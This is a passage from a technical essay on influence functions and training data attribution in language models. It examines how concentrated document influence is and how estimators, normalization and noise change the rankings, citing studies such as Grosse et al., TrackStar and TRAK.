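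Grosse and colleagues suspect that the crude treatment of negative scores makes these shares understate the concentration, so the true figure for the lower end could be well above 12%. But errors in the scores could inflate the largest ones, which would make the shares overstate the concentration. The shares also can't be used to check the exponents, which come from a different model and a group of sequences at least a hundred times smaller.

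### Why small scores suggest many sources

The researchers looked at the scores in nats to judge whether any single document matters much, because shares and exponents would stay the same if every score were a thousand times smaller.

On the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none of the eight queries had a score above 1, while the completions contained much more than 1 nat of information. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned these outputs from many training examples collectively, rather than from one or a handful. They also saw no query where a single sequence dominated, and the scores fell off continuously from the top.

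A completion with an information content of 50 nats shows how this fits with a heavy tail. The model gives such a completion a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². Suppose the highest-scoring document has a score of 0.1. One more copy of it would raise the log-probability from −50 to −49.9. Now let the scores fall off as a power law with a density exponent of 2.28, so that the document at rank r has a score of 0.1 × r^(−0.78). Adding them up gives the following totals. (The example is invented, and no cited paper makes the calculation.)

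| Documents | Combined score in nats | Share of the top 500's influence | Size relative to 50 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.10 | 7% | 0.2% |
| Top 10 | 0.36 | 26% | 0.7% |
| Top 500 | 1.38 | 100% | 2.8% |

Influence is very unequal within the top 500 documents. The first ten, 2% of the group, have about a quarter of its influence, and the first document's score is 128 times the last's. Yet adding one extra copy of each of the 500 would raise the completion's log-probability by less than 1.4 nats. The large differences between scores make the tail heavy, but the influence is still diffuse because even the largest score is small compared with the completion's log-probability.

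The percentages in the last column only compare sizes. They are not shares of a whole, because the influence scores do not add up to the information content, which measures how surprising the completion still is after training. The model has learned more about the completion than that quantity suggests. If the completion is 60 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a model that guessed at random would give it a log-probability of −60 × ln(50,000), or about −649. Training has then improved the log-probability by about 600 nats, and a score of 0.1 is even smaller compared with that improvement.

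The low scores come from the largest model. Two of the sequences that the paper reproduces for the 810-million-parameter model have scores above 1. One is a passage about the band Nickelback, which scores 2.57 for a query whose completion mentions the band. The other scores 1.089 for a word problem about hair clips, but it mostly repeats tokens such as "add", and the authors consider such sequences spurious. The sequences they reproduce for the same two queries on the largest model score 0.096 and 0.083.

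One reason to be careful with the argument from absolute scale is that a score measures the effect of adding one more copy of a sequence to the training data, which can be small even when the model has memorized the text. The researchers tested six famous passages, and in every case the top sequences contained the exact words. Yet the top score for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* on the largest model was only 0.009, while the top score for the Gettysburg Address was 0.452. The top 100 sequences for the *Anna Karenina* line all contained near-identical text, so no single copy had much effect. A model that already predicts a line almost perfectly also has little log-probability left to gain. Small scores therefore can't show whether a model learned from many different documents or from many copies of the same one.

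The content of the top sequences is better evidence against copying. Apart from the famous passages, the researchers found no clear case of the model copying a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph, even when they searched sequences selected for word overlap, where copies should be easiest to find. They acknowledge that the model may have memorized text in subtler ways.

The other reason is that the scan covered only a small part of the corpus, and a heavy tail implies that the rest contains higher scores. If the power law with α = 2.28 held across a trillion-token corpus, about 400 times the size of the scan, the highest score would be 400^0.78, or about 108, times as high. If the top score in the scan were 0.1, the top score in the corpus would be about 11 nats. That is more than a fifth of a 50-nat completion, so the influence would not be diffuse. If 2.28 is a cumulative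 exponent, the factor is only 14 and the top score about 1.4 nats. No cited paper makes this extrapolation, and the power law may well break down long before 11 nats. But Grosse and colleagues expect that they missed some sequences more influential than the ones they show, and their exponents don't settle how much more influential those might be.

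## How the choice of estimator and model changes the ranking

The concentration figures in the 2023 study come from one curvature approximation, EK-FAC, applied to one family of models. Other estimators treat the curvature differently, which can change how documents rank and make the highest scores more or less extreme.

### How estimators treat rare directions

Curvature affects concentration because it depends on how many documents share a gradient direction. In a language model, the Gauss-Newton curvature along a direction is the average squared gradient in that direction, with the target tokens sampled from the model. Suppose m of N documents have a gradient of size 1 along some direction and the rest have a gradient of zero. The curvature there is m/N. If a query also has a gradient of size 1 in that direction, dividing the product of the query and document gradients by the curvature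 and then by N gives each of the m documents a score of 1/m. Each document scores 0.1 nats if ten share the direction and 0.00001 nats if 100,000 do.

Dividing by the curvature can therefore create a heavy tail even when all the gradients are equally long. The table shows how much higher the ten documents score than the 100,000 under different estimators, in a corpus of a million documents with only these two directions. (No cited paper makes this comparison.)

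| Estimator | Weight on a direction with curvature h | Rare score ÷ common score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 1 | 1 |
| Adam statistics applied to one gradient | 1/√h | 100 |
| Adam statistics applied to both gradients | 1/h | 10,000 |
| Exact inverse without damping | 1/h | 10,000 |
| Damped inverse, λ a tenth of the average curvature | 1/(h + λ) | 21 |
| DataInf, same λ | roughly 1/λ | 1.1 |

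The gradient dot product ignores curvature. Its extreme scores come from gradients with large norms and from the few directions in which most gradients are large, so a document that the model predicts badly can rank high for many unrelated queries.

A diagonal correction uses statistics that training has already produced. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of each parameter's squared gradient and divides its updates by the square root of that average. The division amplifies parameters that few documents affect. But if a rare feature is spread across parameters that common text also affects, those averages are all high and the rare feature is not amplified.

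Damping limits the extra weight given to low-curvature directions. With the setting Grosse and colleagues used, no direction can have more than eleven times the weight of one with average curvature. DataInf, a shortcut designed for fine-tuned models, averages the inverses of single-document curvatures instead of inverting their average, which in this example is almost the same as ignoring curvature.

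K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, can produce falsely extreme scores because it assumes that a layer's inputs and output gradients are independent. Suppose an input feature is active on 1% of tokens and an output gradient is nonzero on the same 1%. The true average of the squared product is 0.01, but K-FAC multiplies 0.01 by 0.01 and gets 0.0001. Where damping is light, scores along that direction can be up to a hundred times too high. When the two coincide less often than they would by chance, K-FAC overestimates the curvature and shrinks the scores. The eigenvalue correction avoids both errors along the directions that EK-FAC uses.

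TRAK and TrackStar first compress each gradient by random projection, which multiplies it by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector, and then use the autocorrelation of the compressed gradients as the curvature. Compression makes rare directions share dimensions with common ones, so their low curvature gets mixed with that of the common directions. TrackStar also includes the query gradients in the autocorrelation, as Sindlinger and colleagues explain, which lowers the weight of anything the queries have in common, such as a question template. By contrast, the full TRAK formula has a term that favors documents in rare directions. It divides each score by one minus the document's own share of the curvature, which doubles the score when only two documents share a direction but raises it by 11% when ten do.

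Unrolling methods such as SOURCE and MAGIC analyze the training run instead of the finished model. They track how later training steps change a document's effect on the weights. Each step multiplies the displacement along a direction by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss in that direction. If ηh is 0.001, about 37% of the displacement remains after 1,000 further steps and 0.005% after 10,000. Unrolling methods can therefore give an extreme score to a document that the model saw late in training, which the other estimators would miss because they ignore the order of the data. Sindlinger and colleagues left SOURCE and MAGIC out of their comparison because the methods scale poorly to many queries.

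### Agreement with the target

Grosse and colleagues measured how closely EK-FAC, LiSSA (an older iterative method) and the gradient dot product match the proximal Bregman response function, which is what influence functions approximate in real networks. EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated about equally well with this target, and both did better than the dot product, on small regression and image networks and on the 810-million-parameter language model. For the language model, the top sequences under EK-FAC clearly shared tokens with the query, while those under the dot product had no noticeable relationship to it.

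Each of these correlations used 500 training examples, chosen at random in the small-scale tests. A random sample of 500 contains on average 0.05 documents from the top 0.01%, the group the study used to fit its power laws. These tests therefore support EK-FAC for ordinary documents but provide almost no evidence about the extreme scores.

More accurate curvature estimates generally give better attribution. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) retrained models on subsets of the data and measured how well each estimator predicted the resulting losses. The exact Hessian and the full Gauss-Newton approximation did best, followed by the Gauss-Newton approximation that treats layers separately, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. In three settings, dropping the eigenvalue correction accounted for 41% to 60% of the total curvature error, while replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton approximation accounted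 for less than 4%. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) also found EK-FAC better than K-FAC in every configuration tested.

Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the correction, but they applied K-FAC to compressed gradients and tested whether the top documents were relevant, rather than whether the scores predicted losses. The estimator that gave the best top ten depended on the type of query. K-FAC was best at finding training sentences with the right grammatical construction, for all four constructions tested, and TrackStar was best for facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

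### TRAK's errors

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) works out how much error each step of TRAK adds. It compares two extreme cases: a query identical to a training example, where the influence should be large, and a query independent of all the training data.

TRAK first treats the model's output as linear in its parameters. This introduces an error of the same order as the influence itself, so the exact ranking is unreliable. But the error is large for influential examples and small for unrelated ones, so TRAK can still distinguish the two groups. TRAK then uses a formula to estimate the effect of leaving out one example without retraining, which adds negligible error.

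Random projection distorts the scores most. Reducing d dimensions to k multiplies the scores of identical examples by about k/d, but those of unrelated examples by only about √(k/d). Keeping 1% of the dimensions therefore makes the ratio between them about ten times smaller. Tong and colleagues measured this effect in a simulated classification task with 200 parameters. The last column below is calculated from their results.

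| Method | 5th percentile of identical cases ÷ 95th percentile of independent cases | Identical cases, 95th ÷ 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 | 5.5 |
| After linearization | 1.49 | 6.0 |
| TRAK, 50% of dimensions | 1.11 | 5.9 |
| TRAK, 25% of dimensions | 0.89 | 5.7 |
| TRAK, 10% of dimensions | 0.42 | 9.3 |

When the first ratio is below 1, some unrelated examples score higher than some identical ones. At 10% of the dimensions, the identical cases also differ more from one another than they should. Projection can therefore hide concentration by moving the scores of influential documents closer to the background, and it can also exaggerate the differences among them.

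Taken literally, the theory implies that compressing a billion dimensions to 10,000 would shrink the gap about 300-fold, which would make TRAK useless for language models. However, the main theorems require well-behaved curvature and fewer parameters than training examples. If each 512-token document counts as one example, a trillion-token corpus has about two billion examples, so the theorems don't cover a 7-billion-parameter model. TrackStar's results on facts also suggest that real gradients lose less information when compressed than the theory implies.

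### Poor results on fine-tuned models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mostly answer no to the question in their title, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on small datasets and checked whether the highest-scoring example belonged to the expected category, such as harmful instructions for a harmful response. They tested DataInf, LiSSA and the gradient dot product against a simple alternative that compares the model's internal representations of two texts.

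With 20 harmful examples among 250, the influence methods ranked a harmful example first for between 0.1% and 21% of queries, depending on the method and model. Picking at random would do so for 8%, and representation similarity did so for at least 96%. The influence methods did much better when half the examples were harmful (82% to 95%) and on a set of arithmetic problems (94% to 99%).

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. The first is approximation error, especially from damping. They argue that when the Hessian has low rank, the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so the curvature correction has no effect. LiSSA and the dot product did get nearly identical results in most of their tests. But low rank alone doesn't imply that the correction has no effect. In the few steep directions, where most of the gradients lie, the damped inverse has weight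 1/(h + λ), where h is the curvature and λ is the damping. This differs a lot from 1/λ unless λ is much larger than h. The near-identical results therefore suggest that the damping was too heavy, rather than that curvature is irrelevant.

The second reason is that fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence, and the accuracy of the influence methods fluctuated during training. The third is that changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmful examples and on benign ones moved the parameters the same distance (0.13), but the harmful examples raised the success rate of harmful requests by 91 percentage points and the benign ones by 0.24. An influence score depends on the direction of the movement as well as its length, which weakens this objection.

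Expecting the most influential example to come from the same category also favors representation similarity. Li and colleagues partly address this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. On two of three datasets, the examples chosen by representation similarity gave better models. They did not test EK-FAC or pretraining data, so their results give more reason to doubt estimators that need little compute than to doubt the large studies of concentration.

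### Agreement between methods

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, which are based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models, and word overlap. They ran the comparison on five tasks and seven base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 random documents for each combination.

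How closely estimators agree depends on how one measures agreement. Gradient methods represent the documents in similar ways, but their full rankings agree only moderately, and the rank correlation between gradient similarity and a curvature-based score is negligible. That score uses DataInf's approximation, so this result may not apply to EK-FAC. Agreement between different families of methods is generally low, and the rankings from gradients and from embeddings are almost unrelated. These patterns changed little across base models.

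Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method ranks higher. Within a family, the accuracy was usually above 75%, even for some pairs of methods with negligible rank correlation. They interpret this to mean that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents without agreeing on the full ranking.

A simpler explanation is that a separate regression is fit for each query and can give the score difference a negative weight, so a method that exactly reverses another's order counts as a perfect predictor of it. An accuracy of 75% on random pairs therefore corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of either 0.5 or −0.5. If the correlation averages nearly zero across queries, the two methods probably agree on some queries and reverse each other's order on others. That would be a serious disagreement for anyone interested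 in the top documents.

### Agreement between models

Ruis and colleagues gave the same 36 prompts to their 7- and 35-billion-parameter models, which had the same training data. For each prompt, they correlated the two models' influence scores across all five million documents. The average correlation was 0.02. The highest was 0.19, for a question about the capital of Belgium that both models answered in the same words, and all the others were below 0.11. Within the 7-billion-parameter model, scores for different questions about slopes had an average correlation of 0.32. They conclude that the two models rely on very different data. Grosse and colleagues likewise found that the most influential sequences for small models tend to share words with the query, while those for large models share its theme.

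But a low correlation over five million documents does not mean that the top documents differ. Suppose the positive and negative scores each follow an exponential distribution, which fits the shares that Ruis and colleagues report. The top 500 documents then account for only about 0.5% of the sum of squared scores, or about 1% with the steeper slopes they measured at the top. If the two models gave identical scores to those 500 documents and unrelated scores to all the others, the correlation would be just 0.005 to 0.01. (No cited paper makes this calculation.)

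Their qualitative results suggest some overlap at the top of the two models' rankings. In the top 100 lists for the slope questions, they found 20 documents that show how to calculate a slope. The 7-billion-parameter model's lists contain 18 of them and the larger model's contain 8, so six appear in both. Chance would produce far less overlap, because the smaller model's lists for the 20 slope questions contain at most 2,000 of the five million documents. These lists come from scores divided by the length of the document's gradient, which may have removed some of the noise.

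In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) seem to find the opposite, that data influences small and large models in similar ways. They trained language models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten data distributions, such as Wikipedia or text selected for a particular task. The distributions that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss on a test set generally did the same for the largest model, which took 175 times as much compute to train. The match was poorer on two question-answering datasets, especially for the smallest models.

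The two findings are compatible because Khaddaj and colleagues compare whole training sets, while Ruis and colleagues compare single documents. Suppose 2% of the variance in scores comes from a document's source, on which both models agree, and the other 98% is unrelated between the models. The correlation for single documents is then 0.02. Averaging over 1,000 documents from each source reduces the unrelated part to about 0.1% of the original variance, and the correlation between source averages rises to 0.02/0.021, or about 0.95. Khaddaj and colleagues also mostly averaged losses over a test set, which smooths out differences between questions, and their measurements came from training runs instead of influence estimates.

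Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution to single examples across model sizes, but only for image models and with TRAK. On the ImageNet dataset, they used scores from smaller models to predict the largest model's losses after retraining on random subsets. The correlation between predicted and actual losses fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with models 1,000 times smaller. Both correlations are low, so the two sets of scores could still differ widely. If their errors were unrelated, their correlation with each other would be only 0.21 × 0.19, or 0.04. But the paper also reports that the most helpful and harmful images overlap considerably across model sizes, so the scores probably agreed better than that on those images.

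### Equal concentration with different documents

Two methods can give exactly the same concentration but identify completely different documents as influential. This is because top-k shares, effective numbers and tail exponents depend only on the sorted scores, not on which document has which score. Similar rankings don't guarantee similar concentration either. For example, squaring the ten scores in the earlier graded list (40, 20, 10, …) keeps the ranking but lowers the effective number N₂ from 4.43 to 1.86.

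The comparison of two models by Ruis and colleagues comes closest to testing whether concentration is more stable than the ranking. The top scores follow power laws in both models, even though the scores barely correlate between them. This is consistent with concentration being more stable, but it would also be expected if both tails came from something other than real influence, such as noise or a few gradients with very large norms.

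None of the estimator comparisons described here reports top-k shares or tail exponents for several estimators on the same queries and documents. Schoenegger and Roth have scores from 12 methods, but their sample of 1,000 documents is too small to study the top 0.01%. Sindlinger and colleagues scored about five million sentences with three estimators, which would be enough, but they first scaled every gradient to length 1, and that changes the distribution of the scores.

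## How normalization changes the distribution

An influence score depends on the length of the document's gradient and how closely its direction matches that of the query's gradient. Some studies keep the length in the score and others remove it, and this choice can change which documents rank highest and their share of the total influence.

### Splitting a score into lengths and an angle

In the influence formula, the inverse Hessian comes between the two gradients, but it can be divided equally between them. Multiply each gradient by H^(−1/2), the matrix that gives H⁻¹ when applied twice. Call the results q for the query and d for the document, with the sign of the document's loss gradient reversed. Sindlinger and colleagues show that the score is then an ordinary dot product, so apart from the division by N,

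score = q · d = ‖q‖ × ‖d‖ × cos θ,

where ‖q‖ and ‖d‖ are the lengths and θ is the angle between the two vectors. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) uses the same decomposition for text search and notes that scaling only the query to length 1 leaves the document's length in the score. The query's length is the same for every document, so it has no effect on how concentrated that query's influence is. Unit normalization scales both vectors to length 1, which leaves only the cosine.

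In this invented example, the query has length 1 and the scores are in nats. The first four documents have the same cosine, so their scores differ only because their gradients differ in length.

| Document | Gradient length | Cosine | Score | Share of total | Share after unit normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 50 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 71% | 14% |
| W | 10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 14% | 14% |
| X | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 7% | 14% |
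| Y | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 3% | 14% |
| Z | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 4% | 43% |

Unit normalization moves Z from fourth place to first and lowers the top share from 71% to 43%. The effective number of documents, N₂, rises from 1.9 to 3.8.

The same thing can happen in the tail of a large scan. Suppose gradient lengths follow a power law with density exponent α, and the cosines are unrelated to the lengths. The probability that a document with cosine c scores above x is then proportional to (c/x)^(α−1). Averaging over the cosines changes the constant but not the power of x, so the scores have the same tail exponent as the lengths. A power law in the scores is therefore possible even if no document matches the query unusually well. (No cited paper makes this calculation or the one in the table.)

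Normalization can also increase concentration. If five documents have lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and cosines of 0.16, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, their scores are all 0.16 and each has 20% of the total. After normalization, the first document has 52%.

### What the score means without the length

A normalized score lies between −1 and 1 and is no longer measured in nats. In the example, one more copy of V would raise the log-probability of the completion by 1 nat, and one more copy of Z would raise it by only 0.06. Z nevertheless has the higher normalized score, so that score does not measure how much a document contributed.

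The scale of the cosines also depends on how many dimensions the method uses. Two random directions in a space with k dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√k, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions and 0.004 for 65,536. A score of 0.05 is therefore much less likely to arise by chance in the larger space.

Normalized scores can't exceed 1, so their variance is finite. If the top score is 0.05, scanning more documents can raise it at most 20-fold, whereas a power law with an exponent of 2.28 predicts a 108-fold increase for a corpus 400 times as large. The top 500 normalized scores may still look like a power law, but the fitted exponent can't hold as the corpus keeps growing. Schoenegger and Roth reasonably count raw and unit-length gradients as two separate methods in their comparison.

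### Relative influence

One reply to the objection about lost units is that normalized scores measure a different counterfactual. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) noted that the training examples with the highest influence are often outliers or mislabeled, and that the same few appear for many unrelated queries. They proposed choosing the example with the largest effect on the query for a fixed overall change to the model, which they call relative influence.

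Giving a document extra weight ε moves the parameters by −H⁻¹∇L · ε and changes the query by the score times ε. If the parameters may move at most a distance δ, then ε can be at most δ/‖H⁻¹∇L‖. The largest possible effect on the query is therefore

|score| × δ / ‖H⁻¹∇L‖.

Since δ is the same for every document, it does not affect the ranking. A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead of the movement of the parameters. The divisor is then ‖d‖, the square root of the document's influence on itself, so this version gives the same ranking as unit normalization.

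In the five-document example, Z's gradient is one fiftieth as long as V's, so 50 extra copies of Z would cause the same overall change as one extra copy of V. The 50 copies of Z would add 3 nats to the query's log-probability, while the one copy of V would add 1. The normalized ranking is correct for this comparison, but the comparison is between 50 copies of Z and one copy of V.

Barshan and colleagues tested both kinds of score on image classifiers. With ordinary influence, only 2,704 different training images ranked first for any of 10,000 test digits, and the model gave those images' labels an average probability of 0.17. With the second version of relative influence, 8,776 different images ranked first, and the average probability was 0.94. Ordinary influence thus suggested that a small set of unusual images mattered most for the test digits.

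For each of 100 test digits, they also removed the top training image and retrained the model. The loss on the test digit rose by an average of 0.0106 for images chosen by ordinary influence and 0.0086 for those chosen by relative influence, a difference smaller than the standard errors, which are above 0.002. The combined change in loss across the training set was 0.879 for ordinary influence but only 0.068 for relative influence. Ordinary scores therefore did at least as well at finding the examples with the largest effect on this model, a logistic regression, for which influence formulas are fairly accurate.

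### Evidence from TrackStar

For language models, some evidence suggests that normalized scores are better even at finding the documents with the largest effect. In *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) applied plain influence functions to models with up to 8 billion parameters. Outliers with large gradients often ranked at the top, so they switched to relative influence. The most detailed test is in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), who developed TrackStar at Google DeepMind.

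TrackStar was used to estimate how much each passage in the English part of C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, influenced an 8-billion-parameter model trained on it. The method adjusts each gradient with the optimizer's statistics, compresses the result to 65,536 numbers, applies a curvature correction, and scales the vector to length 1. A passage's score is the dot product of its vector and the query's.

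The 5,415 queries were facts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". One of Chang and colleagues' two main measures of success was the mean reciprocal rank, which divides one by the rank of the first passage that states the fact and averages the result over the queries. It measures influence imperfectly because the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that affect the model most.

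The other measure is the tail-patch test, which records how much the probability of the correct answer changes when the finished model is trained for one extra step on a single retrieved passage. Chang and colleagues averaged this change over the top ten passages for each query. The test is close to the definition of an influence score, except that the additional copy of the passage always comes at the end of training.

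| Method | Candidate set | Mean reciprocal rank | Tail-patch gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TrackStar | 365 million C4 passages | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Without the curvature correction | 365 million C4 passages | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| Also without unit normalization | 365 million C4 passages | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| Raw gradients, unit normalization only | 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | 0.266 | +0.65% |
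| Raw gradients, no correction at all | 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | 0.064 | +0.35% |

On C4, removing unit normalization eliminated almost all of the tail-patch gain. A passage stating the fact appeared in the top ten for 39% of queries with normalization and 1.5% without it. The unnormalized rankings often contained long, irrelevant passages. Normalization made less difference for the Wikipedia sentences, perhaps because sentences vary less in length than web passages.

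In the tail-patch test, the passages that ranked highest without normalization had almost no effect on the answer. This is surprising because the test doesn't limit the overall change to the model, and a passage that affects everything should also affect the query. Normalization pushes such passages down the ranking, so one would expect it to lower the gain. Chang and colleagues conclude that the passages' high scores were mostly error and that normalization has a "denoising effect".

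A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose the gradients of a passage's tokens have equal lengths and unrelated directions. The length of their sum then grows with the square root of the number of tokens, and so does the typical size of an accidental score. An irrelevant passage of 2,000 tokens would have accidental scores about ten times as large as one of 20 tokens. Dividing by gradient length puts both on the same scale, so that a high score indicates an unusually good match. (This model does not appear in any cited paper.)

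The tail-patch test may favor normalized scores, though. Chang and colleagues trained with Adafactor, an optimizer that in its standard form limits the size of each update. If the limit applied during the test, a passage with a long gradient couldn't move the model proportionally further, and the gain would depend mainly on the gradient's direction. In ordinary training, each passage shares an update with many others, so a long gradient still counts for more. The test is therefore strong evidence that raw scores rank passages badly for a single isolated step, but weaker evidence about how much passages contribute during pretraining.

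Tail-patch gains also measure the size of a sentence's effect, which normalized scores do not. On the Wikipedia sentences, the average gain was 1.90% for the top sentence, 1.40% for the top three, 1.18% for the top five and 0.90% for the top ten. These published averages imply average gains of 1.15% for ranks 2 and 3, 0.85% for ranks 4 and 5, and 0.62% for ranks 6 to 10. The top sentence had about three times the average effect of those in the lower half of the list and accounted for 21% of the sum of all ten gains. Each gain comes from a separate training step on the original model, so training on all ten sentences would not necessarily produce that sum.

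### Document length and repeated text

TrackStar sums the gradients of all the tokens in a passage, and C4 passages can have up to 2,048 tokens, so the number of tokens can affect the gradient's length. The documents in Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. all had 512 tokens, so their gradient lengths vary only with the content and how well the model predicts it.

When documents vary in length, normalization can create the opposite bias, in favor of short passages. In the simple model above, a single relevant token adds the same amount to the raw score of any passage, but its contribution to the normalized score shrinks with the square root of the passage's length. One mention of a city would therefore count ten times as much in a 5-token fragment as in a 500-token article. Sindlinger and colleagues found this kind of effect in their models trained on Wikipedia, where 22% of the top ten sentences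 for factual queries were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to unit normalization.

Repetitive text can score highly with or without normalization. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each mention of a word contributes 1 unit in the query's direction and 3 units in directions that differ from one mention to the next. The matching parts add up, while the others partly cancel. With m mentions the cosine is √(m/(m + 9)), which is 0.32 for one mention and 0.96 for 100. Chang and colleagues report a case where the model wrongly answered that the word "Présent" is English, and the third-ranked passage repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English and All Languages" over and over.

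### Adjustments based on the query

Ruis and colleagues divide scores by the completion's information content, which doesn't affect concentration within a query but can reverse comparisons between queries. For example, a top score of 0.10 for a 50-nat completion becomes 0.002 per nat, while a top score of 0.05 for a 10-nat completion becomes 0.005 per nat. The division also affects any share calculated after pooling scores from several queries.

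Scores per nat are not entirely neutral between predictable and surprising completions. For a completion of one token with probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's raw output is 1 − p and the information content is −ln p. The ratio of the two is 0.99 when p = 0.99, 0.72 when p = 0.5, and 0.14 when p = 0.001. Dividing by nats thus almost exactly offsets the shrinking gradients of near-certain completions, but it gives surprising ones lower scores even if the documents are equally relevant. (No cited paper makes this calculation, and longer completions are more complicated because the gradients of different tokens can reinforce or cancel one another.)

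TrackStar includes query gradients in its curvature correction, which reduces the effect of the question template and changes how concentrated influence is for a single query. For C4, Chang and colleagues gave the query gradients a weight of 0.99 so that about 1,000 of the 65,536 dimensions would count for less. On the Wikipedia sentences, including the query gradients raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365 but the tail-patch gain only from 0.87% to 0.90%.

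For example, a query might have 10,000 passages that each contribute 0.001 nats by supporting the template and ten others that each contribute 0.5 nats by supporting the fact. The ten would then have 5 of the 15 nats, or a third of the influence. If the adjustment removed the template component completely, they would have all of it. The new figure would measure influence on what makes this answer different from the others, rather than on the whole completion. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which components to reduce is somewhat subjective.

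### Two rankings in one study

Ruis and colleagues divided the scores only by nats for their quantitative results, including the rank-plot slopes and the shares of influence. For their lists of top documents, they divided the scores by gradient length to filter out noise, so their findings about answers, worked procedures and code are based on a different ranking.

Ruis and colleagues cite Choe and colleagues for the normalization step but describe dividing by the gradient norm, whereas Choe and colleagues divided by the square root of self-influence, which takes curvature into account. In the two-parameter example with curvatures of 4 and 0.5, document B's score was 2.75 times document A's before normalization. Dividing by the gradient norm raises that ratio to 8.0, and dividing by the square root of self-influence raises it to 4.5.

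The unnormalized ranking may have needed filtering because it could put irrelevant documents at the top. For the 35-billion-parameter model, the query with the steepest slope (−0.45, or a density exponent of about 3.2) asked for the slope of a line through two points, and its top document was a page about a lunar eclipse seen from a Pacific island in 1946. This was the only query whose top document seemed entirely unrelated, but irrelevant documents were more common in this model's rankings than in the smaller model's. Ruis and colleagues connect them to the known problem of long gradients, but note that such documents may really be influential.

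The two sets of results therefore don't show that the few documents with most of the influence are worked examples. In the five-document example, someone who read only the top document after normalization would read Z, which has 4% of the influence in nats, and miss V, which has 71%. To connect the rankings, a study would have to report how much of the undivided influence belongs to the documents its researchers read.

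## Noise in the largest scores

Every influence score contains some error, so a document can rank first among five million because it strongly influences the query or because its score is much too high. Ranking by score moves overestimated documents toward the top, where they most affect concentration figures.

### Training noise, estimator randomness and approximation error

Training noise is the variation between models trained on the same data but with different random starting parameters or a different data order. A document that strongly influences one of these models may hardly influence another.

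Some methods for scoring documents' influence on a finished model involve randomness. TRAK and TrackStar use random projections, and EK-FAC measures curvature on a sample of text, with target tokens drawn at random from the model's own predictions. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports that repeating an EK-FAC computation with the same settings sometimes gave different results, probably because of these random draws. The effect may be small for most documents. Ruis and colleagues found a correlation above 0.99 between scores from their EK-FAC code and a public implementation, although this doesn't rule out large errors in the scores of a few top documents.

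Approximation error is the error that would remain even if researchers repeated every random step endlessly. Its sources include EK-FAC's simplified curvature and treating attention layers as fixed.

Averaging over M independent repetitions divides the standard deviation of the noise by √M, but only for noise that differs between repetitions. Suppose a score has training noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 nats, estimator randomness of 0.01 nats and an approximation error of 0.01 nats. Averaging over ten random projections of one model leaves the combined noise from training and the estimator at about 0.03 nats, because the training noise is the same each time. Averaging over ten separately trained models reduces it to 0.01 nats. The approximation error stays at 0.01 nats however many projections or models are averaged.

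Training noise is an error when someone uses one finished model to draw conclusions about what the data teaches models in general. For questions about that model alone, a document's influence is a fixed quantity, whatever other training runs would have produced.

### Why the top score is too high

Write each measured score as x = θ + ξ, where θ is the true influence and ξ is noise that averages zero for every document. Choosing the highest score after the noise is added gives, on average, at least as high a score as always choosing the document with the largest θ. So

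E[max x] ≥ max θ.

The chosen document's own influence can't be larger than max θ, so its score overstates its influence on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) note in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the bias is especially large when many candidates are close competitors. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate the overstatement of the chosen item's value from the overstatement of the best item's value. The difference between the two is the loss from choosing the wrong item.

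In the extreme case, no document has any influence and all the scores are normally distributed noise with the same mean and standard deviation. Such a score has a one in five million chance of being more than 5.07 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of five million scores is expected to be about 5.2 standard deviations above it. A researcher who saw only the highest-scoring document would consider its score overwhelming evidence of influence.

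The 500th-highest score in this case would be about 3.7 standard deviations, so the highest would be only 1.4 times as large. The exponents that Grosse and colleagues reported imply ratios between 52 and 284, if they are density exponents. Normal noise of equal size on every document therefore can't explain the heavy tails, but noise whose size varies between documents could. If it is proportional to gradient length, and gradient lengths follow a power law, the noise follows a power law with the same exponent. (No cited paper makes these calculations for influence scores.)

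When true influence also varies, only part of a high score is noise. If θ is normal with mean zero and variance τ², and the noise is normal with variance σ², the expected influence of a document with score x is

E[θ | x] = x · τ²/(τ² + σ²).

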